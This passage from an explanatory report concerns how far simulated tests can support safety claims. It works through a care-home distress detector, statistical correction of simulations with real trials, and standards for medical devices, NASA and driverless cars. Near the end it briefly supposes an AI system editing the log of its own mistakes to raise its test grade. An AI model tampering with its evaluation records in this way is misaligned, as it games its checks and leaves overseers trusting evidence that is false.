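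The scenes also have to be independent. Suppose a tester makes 3,000 scenes by rendering 30 scripts under 100 kinds of lighting each, and results for the same script correlate at 0.2. By the formula used earlier for repeated actors, these scenes are equivalent to about 144 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 2 per cent, some 20 times higher than if all 3,000 were independent.

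The limit holds only for the mix of scenes in the test. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 scenes take place at night and none produces a failure. The failure rate at night could still be as high as 9.5 per cent. If 30 per cent of real cases happen at night, failures at night alone could affect almost 3 per cent of all cases, although the limit for the whole test was 0.1 per cent.

### Changing the mix

Testers can partly solve this problem by weighting the failure rate for each kind of scene by how often that kind occurs in real life, as in the earlier calculation for residents who slump or sit upright. They can measure the failure rates in simulation, but they have to observe a ward to find the weights.

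*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes a version for cars that also accounts for how badly people would be hurt. Sensors on ordinary vehicles record how often each traffic situation arises, and simulations estimate the chance and consequences of a crash in it. Multiplying these figures for each situation and adding the results gives an overall risk. Because each situation is weighted by how often it arises, testers can stage many more of the rare, dangerous ones than a driver would meet and still get an estimate for normal driving.

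However, the sum leaves out any kind of scene that nobody has thought of. Op den Camp and de Gelder call the number of possible traffic situations virtually infinite, and propose linking databases from different organisations to cover more of them. That should help, but it doesn't show which situations are still missing.

Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce road testing, including simulation, and concluded that none could fully replace it. They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement. But a car supplier that would benefit from shorter road tests collaborated on the work and paid for it, so the conclusion doesn't look like wishful thinking.

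### Correcting a simulation with real trials

If some real testing is unavoidable, its results can be combined with simulated ones using *prediction-powered inference*, a method for combining a small number of trustworthy results with a large number of easily obtained predictions. Here, the simulated results serve as the predictions.

Suppose a detector misses 4 per cent of 10,000 simulated cases of distress. The testers also collect 200 real cases, chosen at random from those on the ward, and build a simulated copy of each one. They run the detector on both versions:

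| | Missed in simulation | Caught in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in reality | 8 | 16 |
| Caught in reality | 2 | 174 |

The detector missed 24 of the 200 real cases and 10 of their simulated copies. In these pairs, the simulation made the failure rate look 7 percentage points too low, so the testers add 7 points to the result from the large simulation:

corrected rate = 4% + (24 − 10)/200 = 4% + 7% = 11%

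The real trials alone would give 24/200, or 12 per cent. The simulation failed on 5 per cent of the copies of the 200 cases but only 4 per cent of the 10,000 scenes, which suggests that the 200 cases were slightly harder than average. The method subtracts one percentage point to correct for this.

The precision depends on how much the real and simulated results differ within each pair. The difference is +1 for the 16 cases missed only in reality, −1 for the two missed only in simulation, and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 18/200 − 0.07², or 0.0851. The simulated results have a variance of 0.04 × 0.96, or 0.0384, so:

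standard error = √(0.0851/200 + 0.0384/10,000) = 2.1 percentage points

For the real trials alone, the standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88/200), or 2.3 points. Adding the 10,000 simulated scenes improves precision only slightly. Testers would need about 246 real cases to get the same precision without the simulation, so the simulated scenes helped as much as about 46 more real cases would have. A million simulated scenes would add little more precision, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 pairs.

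The simulation is useful because eight of its 10 failures were also among the 24 real ones. If its failures were unrelated to the real ones, only about one would coincide by chance. With an overlap of one, the standard error would be 2.8 points, and the testers would get a better estimate by ignoring the simulation. A simulation can therefore be badly wrong about the failure rate and still help, if its failures tend to occur on the same cases as the real ones.

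### A trial with toy vegetables

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used this method on a robot arm that picks up objects. They had about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a digital model of each from a single photograph. They wanted to know how well one controller, which had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, would handle the other objects. They gave partial marks, for example when the robot grasped an object but failed to release it over the plate.

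With 60 paired objects and 700 extra simulated ones, the width of the confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method used over 25 per cent fewer real trials than the team would have needed to reach that width with real trials alone. For a second controller, the saving was over 20 per cent.

The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72 for the first controller and 0.59 for the second. When the team dropped the hardest starting position from the second test, the correlation fell to about −0.05, and the simulation gave no benefit. Without that position, the controller did well with most objects, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences that remained. This is a problem for safety testing because the simulation stopped helping when failures became less common.

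Badithela and colleagues' intervals remain valid for small samples, unlike the simple standard errors above, but only if the real and simulated cases come from the same population. They took the extra simulated objects from existing digital libraries and filtered out those with no real counterpart. They treat this as an approximation, since no large collection of real objects with matching digital models exists.

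For distress, the real half of each pair would be harder to get. Somebody would have to find out whether each resident was really distressed, preferably by asking, and then recreate the episode with an avatar. Also, 200 pairs are too few to measure very rare failures reliably. If the detector missed 1 real case in 1,000, there would be an 82 per cent chance of seeing no misses in 200. In that case, the correction could not show that these failures were missing from the simulation.

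### What regulators ask for

Engineers in other fields have had to judge when a simulation is good enough to support a safety decision. Their standards mostly concern the simulator, which for a distress detector is the test harness.

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for computer models of medical devices. A company first writes down the question it wants to answer and the part the model will play in answering it, called the *context of use*. It then assesses *model risk*, which combines how much the decision depends on the model with how much harm a wrong decision could do. The higher the risk, the more evidence the company needs.

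That evidence comes from two kinds of check. *Verification* tests whether the program correctly implements the model its developers specified. A simulated ward fails this check if a programming error makes residents walk through walls. *Validation* tests whether the model represents reality well enough for the intended use. A ward that runs without errors still fails validation if every resident shouts when upset.

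The US Food and Drug Administration adopted this approach in its November 2023 guidance on simulations in applications for medical devices. The guidance covers simulated clinical trials, such as the breast-imaging trial described earlier, but only if their models are based on physics or other known mechanisms. It does not cover models that only learn patterns from data, so a company could not use it to justify using a language model to simulate a suicidal patient.

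NASA wrote its own standard, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of Columbia. It requires analysts to report how uncertain a result is and to rate separately factors such as the quality of the input data and how well the model has matched real observations. A manager can then see when a prediction comes from a model used far outside the range of its tests. The standard also takes into account the consequences of a wrong decision and how much the decision relies on the model.

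### The new rules for driverless cars

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. They must also test the cars on tracks and in real traffic, and monitor and report on the cars' performance after release.

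Countries belong to two different treaties, so there are two parallel texts, a global technical regulation and UN Regulation No. 185. The session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among those that voted for the global technical regulation on 24 June. A late amendment, also on GlobalAutoRegs, requires manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations.

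This requirement is sensible because a simulator can be good enough for one purpose and not another. For example, a simulator with accurate brakes and tyres but unrealistic rain could be used to study stopping distances on a dry road, but not what the cameras detect in a storm. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, notes that under the rules manufacturers make a case for safety instead of meeting explicit performance figures. This allows different designs, but regulators have to judge whether each case is convincing.

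Op den Camp and de Gelder, writing before the vote, argue that test results have value in such a case only if the manufacturer has also validated the tools that produced them, including the simulator and the tools that choose the scenarios. Even a perfect simulator would give a misleading result if the software that chose its scenarios left out cyclists.

The European Union also has a type-approval rule for automated driving. According to Op den Camp and de Gelder, it requires a system to be free from "unreasonable risk", judged against a competent and careful human driver. They point out that turning this standard into numbers is still a research problem. A developer can therefore run a million simulated journeys without knowing how many failures would be acceptable.

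Many practical details of the UN rules are unsettled too. In September 2026, officials were still revising the document that explains how to interpret them, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A separate workshop considered whether manufacturers could use virtual tests in place of physical ones under other UN vehicle rules. The open questions GlobalAutoRegs lists include two that a manufacturer would need answered before replacing a crash test with a simulation: how to define levels of credibility and how large a safety margin to leave for uncertainty.

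### More evidence for higher stakes

The idea of model risk transfers easily to a distress detector. The same harness could be good enough for one use and quite inadequate for another:

| Use of the detector | If it misses someone | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two versions during development | Nobody is harmed yet | Repeatable scenes that separate distress from posture and other signs |
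| Prompting extra visits while carers keep their usual rounds | A carer finds the person on the next round | Also, false-alarm rates from ordinary days on the ward |
| Replacing some of the night rounds | Nobody may come until morning | Also, real cases of distress at night, a failure limit set in advance, and monitoring after the change |

In the first row, the simulation only has to rank the two versions correctly, which simulated robot trials have often done even when the success rates they estimated were far off. In the last row, it matters how many residents the detector misses and who they are.

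A use can also move down the table without anyone deciding it should. If carers come to trust the detector and start skipping rounds, the home is relying on it much more than the original tests justified. A manager should therefore check how staff use the detector as well as how accurate it is.

### The weakest link

In their June 2026 framework for AI sandboxes, meaning controlled environments for testing AI, Singh and colleagues add a rule for combining different kinds of evidence. They list 15 aspects of a test, such as how realistic its sensors are, whether others can repeat it, and whether its results have matched reality. A reviewer grades each aspect as absent, weak, moderate or strong. The overall grade is the lowest among the aspects that the claim depends on:

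support for a claim = lowest grade among the aspects it needs

Suppose a harness for the distress detector is strong on repeatability and control over the scenes, moderate on visual realism, and weak on evidence from real residents. The claim that the detector will work on a ward depends on all four, so it is only weakly supported. Increasing the number of scenes from 1,000 to 100,000 wouldn't strengthen that support, but a comparison with real residents could. The narrower claim that the detector flagged 90 per cent of the distressed avatars in these scenes doesn't depend on evidence from real residents, so it could be strongly supported.

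Singh and colleagues also give the example of a cyberattack detector that researchers can test on a small working water-treatment plant with real controllers. The researchers can record almost everything that happens in the plant. But even though the equipment is real, the test in this example gives only weak support for using the detector at another plant, because that plant may have different equipment and attackers may get in another way.

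Suppose an AI agent completes tasks on imitation websites, and someone concludes that it would be safe to give it access to real accounts. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because it didn't show that the permission controls on real accounts would hold.

Developers can sometimes compensate for a weak link by adding an independent safeguard. A robot whose AI controller is unreliable may still be safe near people if a separate system always stops it in time. The developers then need strong evidence about the stopping system and less about the controller. But if both rely on the same camera, a fault in it could make both fail. In the care home, hourly rounds would be an independent safeguard only as long as carers made them whether or not the alarm had gone off.

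The framework also covers tampering with the test. A system that can edit the log of its own mistakes could raise the grade for a claim without becoming safer, so Singh and colleagues want evidence that the records are intact. Such evidence matters more for an AI agent with access to files than for a camera that detects falls.

The rule's main advantage is that a developer can't use an impressive result in one area to make up for missing evidence in another. But its grades are crude, because a claim with one weak aspect gets the same grade as a claim with ten. Singh and colleagues also stress that even a strong grade is not a probability of safety. Reviewers have to decide which aspects a claim needs, and a developer could get a better grade by arguing that an inconvenient one is irrelevant. Singh and colleagues forbid this, but they leave the decision to the reviewer where no standard settles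 it. They graded the examples themselves and ran no new experiments, so there is no evidence yet that claims with higher grades hold up better after deployment.
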